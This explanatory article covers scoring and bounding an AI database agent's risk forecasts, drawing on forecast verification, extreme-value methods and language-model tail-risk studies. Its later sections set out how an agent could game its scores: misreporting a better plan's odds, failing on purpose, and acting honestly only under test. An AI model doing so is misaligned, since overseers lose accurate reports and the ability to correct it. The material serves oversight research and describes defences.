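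Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated cases. In each, the outcome came from a normal distribution with variance ⅔, whose mean varied from case to case. The perfect forecaster knew the mean and stated the correct distribution. The unconditional forecaster always stated the long-run distribution. The extremist knew the mean but added 2.5 to it every time. The table gives their continuous ranked probability scores (CRPS), where lower is better:

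| Forecaster | All cases | Only the largest 5% of outcomes | All cases, weighted towards large values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster when all cases are scored, but the best when only extreme outcomes are scored. This advantage disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because the perfect forecaster then predicts the extremes well too. Outages that depend on traffic and chance are probably not that predictable.

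Giving outages extra weight is a milder version of the same mistake. Suppose the shop uses the Brier score but counts each plan that caused an outage *w* times. If the agent believes the risk is *q*, it gets its best expected score by stating

*wq* / (*wq* + 1 − *q*).

With a weight of 10, an agent that believes the risk is 0.05 should state 0.34. The weighted score is no longer proper.

Even an honest, calibrated agent looks inaccurate if overseers group its forecasts by what happened. Suppose the agent gives each of 100 plans a 0.10 risk of an outage, and 10 of them cause outages. The forecasts were calibrated, but a review of those 10 plans would find that the agent had put the risk at only 0.10 each time. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same problem in a supermarket that sells out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether the forecast was too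 low. Overseers can avoid this problem by grouping plans by their stated probability, as a reliability diagram does. A hit rate also covers only the plans that caused outages, so overseers need to report the false-alarm rate with it.

For yes-or-no harms, the shop can emphasise important cases by weighting plans instead of outcomes. For example, it could decide before the test that each irreversible plan counts ten times as much, whether or not it causes harm. The score stays proper because the agent can't change the weight by stating a different probability.

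For harms that vary in size, the usual remedy is the threshold-weighted CRPS:

∫ *w*(*t*) [*F*(*t*) − 1(*x* ≤ *t*)]² d*t*.

Here *F*(*t*) is the stated probability that an outage will last at most *t* minutes, *x* is its actual length (zero if there was no outage), and *w*(*t*) is the weight. If the shop cares only about outages longer than 30 minutes, it can set *w*(*t*) to 1 from 30 minutes upwards and to 0 below. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) shows that this weighting gives the same score as replacing every value below the threshold with the threshold, in both forecast and outcome, and then calculating the ordinary CRPS.

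Suppose that one in ten plans of a certain kind causes a 60-minute outage and the rest cause none. A calibrated agent gives the outage a probability of 0.10, and an alarmist agent gives it 0.50. The calibrated agent's penalty is 30 × 0.9² = 24.3 minutes on plans that cause the outage and 30 × 0.1² = 0.3 minutes on the others. The alarmist's penalty is 30 × 0.5² = 7.5 minutes on every plan. The alarmist therefore has the lower penalty on plans that cause the outage, but the calibrated agent has the lower average over all plans, at 2.7 minutes against 7.5.

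Weather researchers now use this score to compare AI models with physics-based ones on extreme rain, as in *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025). *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses a variant that removes miscalibration before scoring, so it measures only how informative a forecast could be. An overseer who acts on the stated probabilities needs the version that penalises miscalibration.

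Weighting doesn't necessarily make it easier to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. Lerch and colleagues simulated a contest between a correct distribution and one with a slightly wrong shape. When the weighted scores covered only the far tail, tests based on the ordinary logarithmic score identified the correct distribution much more often. This is because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, when one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test between them compares the probabilities they gave to all the outcomes, including the ordinary ones. A shop choosing between two agents could therefore start with their logarithmic scores over all 2,000 plans, then use the weighted score to check how well the better agent predicts long outages.

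## What a record without accidents can show

None of the 2,000 test plans destroyed data permanently, and that is the only evidence the shop has for checking the agent's estimate of a 0.0001 risk of such a loss from splitting the orders table. The scores for warnings can't test that estimate because they need at least one loss.

That count still puts a limit on the risk. If each plan independently destroys data with probability *p*, the chance that *n* plans in a row do no such damage is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

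(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln 0.05 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

For 2,000 plans without an accident, the statistical rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/2,000, so the shop can say with 95% confidence that the accident rate is below 0.15%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the limit rises to 0.23%.

By the same formula, the shop would need about 30,000 clean plans to bound the risk at 1 in 10,000. Even an agent whose true risk is half that, 1 in 20,000, would produce 30,000 clean plans in a row only 22% of the time. After a single loss, the shop would need about 47,000 plans in total to support the same bound.

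The limit applies to the average over plans like the ones tested. If only 100 of the 2,000 plans were irreversible, and only those could destroy data, the limit for irreversible plans is 3%. It is also 3% if the plans came from 100 templates and all plans from the same template would have had the same outcome.

### Risks that a clean record can't tell apart

Suppose the agent puts the risk of data loss at 1 in 100,000 for every plan, but the true risk is 1 in 1,000. There would still be a 13.5% chance (0.999²⁰⁰⁰) that 2,000 plans all ran without data loss. If the agent were right, the chance would be 98%, so a record without losses is about seven times as likely if the agent is right. An overseer who thought the two figures equally plausible should be 88% sure of the agent's figure after seeing such a record. One who gave the agent's figure a 10% chance should now give it 45%.

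A clean record gives almost no extra support to an agent that claims a much lower risk. The record would be only 7.4 times as likely if the risk were one in a billion as it would be at 1 in 1,000, because its probability can't exceed 100%. And if the true risk is 1 in 10,000, a clean record is little help in showing that an agent's claim of 1 in 100,000 is wrong, since the chance of a clean record is 82% at the true risk and 98% at the claimed one.

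When the stated risks vary from plan to plan, the shop can add them up to get the number of losses the agent expects, such as 0.2 over the 2,000 plans. A record with no losses rules out only a true total above 3 at 95% confidence, so the real risks could still be 15 times as high as the agent said.

### Why testing alone runs out

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes the classic argument about such limits. Civil aircraft had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

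They asked what a tester with no prior opinion should believe after *t*₀ hours without a failure. If the tester starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, the probability of another *t* hours without a failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. After a thousand clean hours, the odds of a thousand more are even. Even odds of a billion clean hours would require a billion hours of testing, which is over 100,000 years. Likewise, after the shop's 2,000 clean plans, the odds that the next 2,000 will be clean are about even. Software faults can easily stay hidden for that long. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

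Testers do have opinions about a system before they test it, often with good reason. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how strong those opinions would have to be. In one of their examples, a tester sees 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours without one. The tester must have put that chance at about 46% before the test, so the test raised it by about four percentage points.

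The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on where the prior confidence comes from. A developer's past successes provide only limited confidence. If all ten earlier products met the standard, a tester who began with no opinion should still allow a 1 in 12 chance that the next one won't, and nobody has a good measure of how similar the new product is to the old ones. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the software, which may not match the real system or its surroundings. Combining these kinds of evidence with a test without failures gives more confidence than any one alone, but in the pair's view not dramatically more.

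*Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on*, a 2011 review of the argument by its original proponents, emphasises a better reply. Some evidence suggests that a system can't fail in a given way at all. For example, the database agent's account may have no permission to touch the backups. Say the overseer is 90% sure that this makes permanent loss impossible, and has no idea how large the risk is if she is wrong. After 2,000 plans without a permanent loss, her average estimate of the risk per plan should be no higher than about 1 in 50,000. A large risk would probably have caused a loss during the test, and a small one adds little to the average. If she is only 50% sure, the limit is about 1 in 7,000.

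This is a real gain, but it depends on the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. They also point out that cheap simulation has made very long tests possible, so the doubt is now about whether the test equipment is correct. The shop could run 30,000 plans in a sandbox, but if there is a 1% chance that its checks can't detect data loss, more clean runs won't reduce that 1%.

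### Extrapolating from milder harms

The shop has no data losses to study, but it does have 40 outages and many shorter slowdowns. Ferro (2007), in *Verification for deterministic forecasts of rare, binary events*, proposed using milder events to estimate how well forecasts would detect rarer ones. The method needs a predicted and an actual size for each event, such as the length of a disruption. As in the Scottish rainfall study, the shop sets its thresholds so that there are as many warnings as events, here a small share *p* of the plans. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, then implies under mild conditions that

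hit rate = *κ* × *p*^(1/*η* − 1),

where the shop estimates *κ* and *η* from its milder cases. Suppose the agent picks out 65% of the worst tenth of disruptions and 50% of the worst fiftieth. The exponent is then about 0.16, and the formula predicts a hit rate of 21% for disruptions so severe that only 1 plan in 10,000 causes them.

The formula holds only when *p* is small. A looser threshold gives the shop more data but a less accurate model. Ferro recommends checking the model's fit as well as the reasoning behind it. The rare harm must also be on the same scale as the mild ones. A day-long outage may be a worse version of an hour-long one, but permanent data loss can come from a broken backup that never causes an outage.

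*Verification of Extreme Weather*, by Stephenson and Ferro, lists pooling events as another remedy. Fifteen shops with 2,000 accident-free plans each would together have the 30,000 needed to bound the risk at 1 in 10,000, provided the agent is equally risky in all of them.

### Counting near misses

Suppose records are permanently lost only if a plan deletes the wrong ones and the backup can't restore them. In the test, 20 plans deleted the wrong records, and the backup restored them every time. If separate checks show that 1 restoration in 500 fails, the risk of permanent loss appears to be the 0.01 chance of a wrong deletion times the 0.002 chance of a failed restoration, or 1 in 50,000.

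That calculation assumes the two failures are independent, but a plan that moves a table might both lose orders and drop the table from the nightly backup. If one wrong deletion in ten also spoils the backup, the risk is 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem when separate teams write programs for the same task. Using several of the programs together improves reliability, but by much less than it would if their failures were independent, partly because the teams make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

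The 20 near misses can't show whether the failures are independent. Twenty successful restorations are consistent with a backup failure rate of up to 14%. With a 1% rate of wrong deletions, that limits the rate of permanent loss to 0.14%, almost exactly the limit that the rule of three gave without the near misses. The shop could cause 1,000 realistic wrong deletions in a sandbox. If the backup restored the records every time, the limit on its failure rate would fall to 0.3%, and the limit on permanent loss would fall to about 3 in 100,000, assuming the same 1% rate of wrong deletions.

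### Provoking failures and reweighting them

Importance sampling applies the same idea to the model itself. Researchers make failures more common, then correct for how much more common they made them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a language model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sampled *k* answers from it and calculated

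estimated risk = (1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *P*(*x*ᵢ) / *Q*(*x*ᵢ).

Here *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, *P* is the probability of that answer under the original version, and *Q* is its probability under the unsafe version. If half the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times less likely under the original, the estimated risk is 1 in 10,000. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate risks of about that size.

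The same researchers showed that testing only one response per request can miss harmful behavior. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests, and its most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

The estimate is right only if the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can, and in practice it must produce them often enough to appear in the sample. If the unsafe version destroys data by dropping tables but the original would corrupt backups, the estimate will probably be far too low. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a request can change the risk by orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one plan may not hold for a slightly different one. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) cautions that provoking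 many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

In 2024, Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with extrapolation on a narrower problem, estimating how often a language model produces a particular rare output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies the same problem for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It notes that a search for inputs that trigger the rarest outputs often finds none, which makes the estimate zero. Its own method splits the event into stages. For example, a one-in-a-million event might consist of six stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance once the previous one has happened. Estimating the probability of each stage takes far fewer samples than estimating that of the whole event directly.

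*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids creating an unsafe model by sampling only from the original. The method focuses sampling on partly written answers that seem more likely to end in failure. Such methods save effort only if failures show warning signs as they develop, and a single mistaken command may show none.

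### Forecasting the riskiest cases

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from test requests without provoking misbehaviour. For each request, they measure the probability *p* that the model misbehaves, which is informative even when no misbehaviour has occurred. They convert *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score at least as high. The points often lie close to a straight line, which they extend to much larger numbers of requests.

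For the database agent, suppose 1 plan in 100 has at least a 0.001 chance of a wrong deletion, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 0.01 chance. As the chance *p* rises from 0.001 to 0.01, −ln *p* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the straight-line trend continues, it falls by another third each time the plans considered are ten times rarer. The riskiest plan in 10,000 would then have about a 5% chance of a wrong deletion, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%.

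When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for dangerous information to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. They assumed the test requests came from the same source as the later ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and it underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models. They note that the method assumes the line stays straight far beyond the data and the test includes the riskiest kinds of input. If one prompt in a hundred million is of a uniquely dangerous kind, a test of a million will probably contain none, and the line will describe only the rest. To fix this, they train the model so that its failures follow the line. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in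 an artificial password game, but typically by only about 3 for a small model on the toxic prompts.

### Weather records as a test of extrapolation

AI weather models learn from past weather, so record-breaking days test whether their forecasts hold beyond their training data. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found that they did not. The published version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), counted 162,751 cases of record heat in 2020, each in one grid cell at one time. Most of the AI models beat HRES, the leading physics-based model, on ordinary temperatures, but HRES had smaller errors on record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast ranges. The AI models' errors also grew with the margin by which a record was broken, as if their predictions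 had a soft cap.

Three papers in October 2026 disputed what this showed. One of them, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), shares its second author with the original study. It counted warnings of record heat in 2022:

| Model | Records missed | Warnings that were false | Warnings per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
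| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES did best when Biegert and colleagues scored only the records that happened, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. It did worse than all three AI models at longer ranges when the score included false alarms. That score isn't neutral either, since it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. When Biegert and colleagues separated information from miscalibration, they found that the models carried similar amounts of information about records.

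Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that the original comparison was unfair. Training the AI models to minimise squared error led them to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which seldom breaks a record even when one is quite likely, whereas HRES simulates one possible future. The fairer test compares ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. For record heat three days ahead, two AI ensembles had Brier scores 21% and 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles.

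The advantage seems to persist well beyond the old records. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) raised the threshold in steps to two standard deviations above the previous record, measured by how much the monthly maximum varies from year to year. For heat two days ahead, four AI ensembles' lead over the physics-based one grew from 18–34% at the old record to 55–62% at the highest threshold, though only 28 cases reached that threshold. Much of the gain came from avoiding false alarms, because the physics-based ensemble forecast such heat eight times as often as it happened. For wind, some of the AI models lost their lead at the higher thresholds.

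The results also depended on which data were treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues found that two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contained about 623,000 and 796,000 cases of record heat, but only 317,000 cases appeared in both. The AI models' advantage became inconsistent when they were tested against one of the reconstructions, though measurements from weather stations supported the advantage.

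These results are good evidence that AI forecasts can stay useful beyond local records, but weaker evidence about unprecedented events because, as Van Velthoven and colleagues note, a record in one place may resemble weather from elsewhere in the model's training data. The researchers could also check the forecasts against many thousands of records, while the shop has had no data losses. It can still imitate their method by setting aside its worst outages, extrapolating from the milder ones and checking whether the result fits those it set aside.

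### When to disregard a tiny probability

From the test alone, the overseer can conclude with 95% confidence that plans like those tested destroy data less than 0.15% of the time. This isn't enough to establish that the risk of splitting the orders table is 1 in 10,000. A clean record is about six times as likely at that risk as at 1 in 1,000, but the test doesn't rule out 1 in 1,000 because it is also below the 0.15% limit.

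A stated risk is also hard to believe when it is far smaller than the chance that the agent has overlooked something. Suppose the agent puts the risk of data loss at 1 in a million, but 1 preview in 100 misses an important consequence, and 1 in 100 of the plans with such previews destroys data. The average risk is then at least 1 in 10,000. Even if no data is ever lost, the shop can measure how often previews miss something by comparing the system before and after each plan and checking the changes against the preview.

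An unusually high risk estimate deserves more attention than a low one. If the agent nearly always puts the probability of data loss at 1 in 100,000 and then gives one plan 1 in 200, the overseer should find out why. The agent may rank plans correctly even if its probabilities are wrong, and checking one plan takes little work.

For the low numbers, the overseer can make the decision twice, once with the agent's stated 0.0001 and once with the test's limit of 0.0015. If losing the database would cost the shop $5 million, the expected loss is $500 in the first case and $7,500 in the second. An extra backup that would prevent the loss is worth buying at $100 in both cases, so the stated number doesn't affect the decision. At $2,000, the backup is worth buying only if the risk is near the limit. In that case, she should disregard the agent's number unless she has other evidence for it, such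 as a tested restriction on what the agent can delete. If the test didn't include plans of this kind, she should disregard the limit as well.

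## When the AI gains by predicting falsely

Unlike a weather forecast, an agent's forecast about its own plan can affect the outcome. It helps determine which plan the overseer runs, and so which forecasts can be scored. The agent then carries out the plan itself, so it can also affect whether the forecast comes true. Researchers call a forecast performative if it influences what it predicts.

The usual proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast can influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

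### Talking down the better plan

Suppose the database agent offers two plans for the same job. Plan A succeeds 60% of the time and plan B 10%, and the agent knows this. The overseer runs whichever plan the agent says is more likely to succeed, and the shop scores the agent by its Brier loss on the plan that runs.

| What the agent states | Plan that runs | Real chance of success | Expected Brier loss |
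|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.60, B 0.10 (honest) | A | 60% | 0.24 |
| A 0.05, B 0.10 | B | 10% | 0.09 |
| A 0.60, B 0.70 | B | 10% | 0.45 |

An honest forecast of *p* has an expected loss of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 for plan A and 0.09 for plan B, because B fails more reliably. The agent can get B run just by rating A below it. This false forecast adds no loss, because A never runs. Overstating B's chance of success would raise the agent's expected loss, because B does run and usually fails.

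The plans the agent rated 0.10 would succeed 10% of the time, so its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated and sharper than an honest agent's. The shop could discover the lie only by testing plan A.

The incentive to predict falsely exists only when the better plan is harder to predict. If A succeeded 95% of the time, its expected loss would be 0.0475, and the agent would do better by predicting honestly. When harms are rare, the safer plan is usually also the more predictable one, which reduces the problem. But an agent might then exaggerate the risks of useful work so that the overseer picks a plan that changes almost nothing. And if the shop adds up losses instead of averaging them, an agent whose plans are all refused gets a perfect total of zero.

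Scoring skill against a reference forecast doesn't solve the problem either. In a decision market, experts take turns revising forecasts of what each option would lead to, and earn money by improving on the previous forecast. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market forecasts are a 60% chance that the first would finish on time and an 80% chance that the second would. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert reports honestly, the manager hires the second developer, and the expert earns nothing because the forecast for that developer was already right. If the expert instead pushes the second developer's figure below 70%, the manager hires the first, and the expert profits from correcting the first developer's forecast. Similarly, an agent scored on skill could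 gain by steering the overseer towards plans for which the reference forecast is poor.

In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can remove the incentive to predict falsely if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats success and failure alike, so an honest forecaster expects the same score for a plan that succeeds 10% of the time as for one that succeeds 90% of the time. Both are easier to predict than a 60% plan, so the forecaster expects a better score if the 10% plan runs than if the 60% plan does. Boeken and colleagues proved a related result for decision makers who may choose in other ways. Without some restriction on how they choose, ordinary scores such as the Brier score can even reward false forecasts about the plan that runs.

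An asymmetric rule can avoid the first result by rewarding success as well as accuracy. If the agent earns 1 point for a success, minus its Brier loss, an honest forecast earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. That is 0.36 for plan A and 0.01 for plan B, so the agent now scores higher if the overseer runs A. But the shop has to define success correctly. If it doesn't count outages as failures, the agent gains by recommending plans that finish the job but take the shop down. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds that this kind of reward can fail when the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or whether they can report it honestly.

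### Running plans at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues found another remedy in 2011. The decision maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, and the scorer divides each penalty by that chance. Suppose the overseer runs the higher-rated plan 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time. An honest agent's expected loss is

0.9 × (0.24 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09 / 0.1) = 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33.

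The chances cancel out, so the agent can't reduce its loss by changing which plan is more likely to run. Stating 0.05 for plan A now raises the expected loss to 0.63, because A sometimes runs.

The same researchers proved that if some option has no chance of being chosen, no scoring rule can make honesty about every option the single best strategy. This is a serious obstacle for an overseer, who can't agree to run a plan that might destroy the database, even occasionally. Even if she ran a plan only once in 10,000 times, she would have to multiply its penalty by 10,000, and the agent would need a vast number of trials to learn from it. Hudson also notes that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose.

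A sandbox can make random checks safer. Suppose the shop tests a random tenth of all proposed plans in the sandbox, whatever their forecasts, and scores the agent only on those tests. The agent then gains nothing by forecasting a worse result for plan A than it expects, because the forecast doesn't change A's chance of being tested. This works only if the sandbox gives realistic results.

### Setting predictors against each other

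Hudson's solution uses at least two predictors and scores each one relative to the others. With two predictors, each one's score is the other's Brier loss minus its own, so the scores always add up to zero. Neither predictor gains an advantage if the overseer runs a plan that is easy to predict.

In the earlier example, suppose both predictors falsely rate plan A at 0.05 and honestly rate plan B at 0.10. The overseer runs B, and both score zero. But one predictor can do better by giving its true estimate for A, 0.60. If the overseer believes the most favourable forecast for each plan, she now runs A. The honest predictor expects to score (0.60 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.30, and the other expects to lose the same amount. The shared lie is therefore unstable, and so is overstating B, because an honest rival would gain when B ran.

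Hudson proved that, with this way of choosing, the overseer runs the best plan and the predictors forecast it honestly whenever no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. No other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this. Under some further conditions, the overseer can also get honest forecasts for several plans by randomizing only among those she would be willing to run if she knew the truth, so she never has to risk a dangerous one.

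The main proof assumes that every predictor has access to the true probabilities, which real predictors lack. Two copies of one model may also make the same mistakes. If both wrongly rate plan B at 0.80, their losses cancel and neither is penalized for the error. If the overseer believes the most favourable forecast, the optimizer's curse also returns when forecasts are noisy. With two predictors, she can average the forecasts instead, if she ranks plans by expected value. With three or more, averaging may fail unless the predictors can coordinate or she occasionally leaves one out at random.

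Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let predictors learn from their influence on a simulated decision maker. Under ordinary scoring, a predictor became very accurate about the actions the decision maker took, but its accuracy across all actions soon fell sharply and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the results kept improving.

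In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Zero-sum competition between two slightly different versions of the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than training without any reward for influence. Nobody has shown that this works for language models that forecast real plans.

### Making the forecast come true

An agent can also gain after the overseer has made her choice. If only the Brier score matters, an agent can predict a 0% chance of success, fail on purpose and get a perfect score. An overseer would refuse such a plan, but in training there may be no overseer to refuse it.

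Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that language models can learn this trick. They trained a small Qwen model to answer questions and state its confidence, using several different rewards. The table shows how often it answered correctly on questions about a set of texts, two of which the researchers had removed at random:

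| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correct answers minus Brier loss | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correct answers minus twice the Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier loss only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Brier score alone, the model stopped giving real answers. Some models gave responses such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which are perfectly calibrated but useless.

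A short calculation explains the results for the mixed rewards. If the reward subtracts *k* times the Brier loss, an honest model with a chance *p* of answering correctly earns *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*) on average. Failing on purpose with a confidence of 0 earns 0. Honest effort earns *p*² when *k* is 1, which is never less than 0, but *p*(2*p* − 1) when *k* is 2, which is negative if *p* is below one half. The model then earns more by failing on purpose on questions it would probably get wrong, and its accuracy did fall most, in relative terms, on the hard questions.

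*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) had already proposed the safe combination, with *k* equal to 1. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* used a similar reward for its household agent, plus a small term to keep the confidence scores away from 0 and 1. The agent succeeded in 20.1% of attempts before training and 19.4% after, so there was no sign that it had learned to fail.

Forecasts can also influence events without any sabotage. Suppose the overseer gives promising plans more time and attention, so that every 4 percentage points added to the stated chance of success add 1 point to the real chance. If the agent states 0.70, the plan succeeds 70% of the time, so the forecast is honest. But the agent gets its best expected Brier score by stating 0.80, which lowers its expected loss slightly, from 0.210 to 0.205. The real chance then rises only to 72.5%, so the agent overstates it by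 7.5 points.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) calculated how large such errors can be. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no outcome, the gap between the stated and real probability is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 0.5. Here the limit is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, and the agent's best forecast reaches it. They also simulated 948 cases with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen influences. The average straight-line distance between the five stated probabilities and the five real ones was 0.10.

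A different scoring rule helps only when there are two outcomes and the influence has a known limit. Some rule can then make the error arbitrarily small, but it may penalize an error near one probability far more than the same error near another, and an agent may neglect the errors with small penalties. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

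A question can also have more than one self-fulfilling forecast. In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove right because of how readers react. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer 10%, the forecast that protects the bank.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studied whether audits could keep such forecasters honest. In the shop's example, an expected penalty of 4.5 times the squared misstatement would lower the forecast that benefits the agent most from 0.80 to 0.71. Larger penalties would bring it closer to 0.70 but never all the way. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to penalize an AI, and that an auditor may be unable to tell a false forecast from a plausible one.

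A better approach is to keep the forecast from affecting the outcome. The agent could forecast what will happen "if the plan runs at 2 a.m. with a one-hour window", so that the overseer's reaction no longer matters. Boeken and colleagues showed that a conditional forecast is sure to have a correct answer only if its conditions cover every way the forecast affects the outcome. One of those ways is through the agent's own conduct. The conditions should therefore include the exact commands, and separate software should run them so that the agent can't improvise.

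### Whether present models have these incentives

Whether a model gains by predicting falsely depends mainly on how developers train it. A model gains nothing from a good prediction score if the score never affects its training or whether anyone uses the model. Training on stored outcomes is also fairly safe, because a new forecast can't change an old result. Oesterheld and colleagues found that several training methods lead to honest forecasts if they hold the outcome probabilities fixed while adjusting the forecast. The danger is greatest when developers reward a model for predicting outcomes that it can influence during training, as in the experiments by Tan and colleagues.

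Current agents' errors don't look like a response to this incentive. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents greatly overstate their chances of success, whereas an agent trying to get an easy-to-predict plan run would understate a better plan's chances. Overstatement could help an agent win approval, but every attempt in that study went ahead regardless of the forecast, so ordinary error is a simpler explanation.

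Models also tend to describe their own behaviour too favourably. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would do things such as misuse a tool or give in to pressure, then compared the answers with the models' measured behaviour. The models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 points lower than those of "capable AI agents in general". The researchers could not fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

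Hudson lists several ways the incentive could arise unintentionally. A model might learn to search for whichever forecast will score best, harmlessly while it trains on historical data, and then keep doing so in a job where its forecasts affect events. Selection could have the same effect as training. If the shop tries several agents each month and keeps the one with the best live score, it will favour agents that steer the overseer towards predictable plans.

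### Honest only during tests

Relying on a test, even one with the right incentives, means assuming that the agent will forecast the same way afterwards. Research in 2025 and 2026 found that leading models can often tell a test from real use, and that some behave better when they think they are being tested. This makes a good test record less reassuring, though it isn't evidence that any model deliberately gives false forecasts in real use. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their experiments can't detect whether a model recognised the test, so the very low rates of misconduct in some of the most advanced models might not carry over to real use.

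An agent doesn't have to recognise every test to escape detection. Suppose 500 plans have an outage risk of 0.02 and another 100 have a risk of 0.20. In real use, the agent states 0.02 for all 600, but it reports the higher risk honestly whenever it recognises a test, which it does nine times out of ten:

| | Plans rated 0.02 | Expected outages among them | Outage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 510 | 12 | 2.4% |
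| Real use | 600 | 30 | 5.0% |

A calibrated agent could easily have produced this test result by chance. The log from real use would expose the problem, because the low forecasts get dangerous plans approved and the log then records the outages they cause. An agent that exaggerated risks would be harder to catch, since the overseer would refuse the plans that could prove it wrong. The log is also a poor safeguard against permanent data loss, because the first sign of a false forecast might be the loss itself.

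### Partial defences

No single measure deals with all three problems:

| Defence | Talking down the better plan | Steering events to fit the forecast | Honesty only during tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate predictor | still possible if its training rewards accuracy only on plans that run | prevented if the predictor can't affect the run | still possible |
| Scores kept out of training and selection | no reward for it | no reward for it | still possible for other reasons |
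| Unannounced checks | detectable if they include refused plans | hard to detect, because the forecast comes true | detectable if the agent doesn't recognise the check |

A separate predictor lacks whatever the agent knows about itself, but that loss may be small. In one comparison, Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact questions from a test of their behaviour. The models' predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.24 with what they did. When the same models answered for AI agents in general, the correlation was 0.28. In another comparison, each model saw part of its own past record and predicted the rest with a correlation of 0.19, while a separate model given the same record had a correlation of 0.28.

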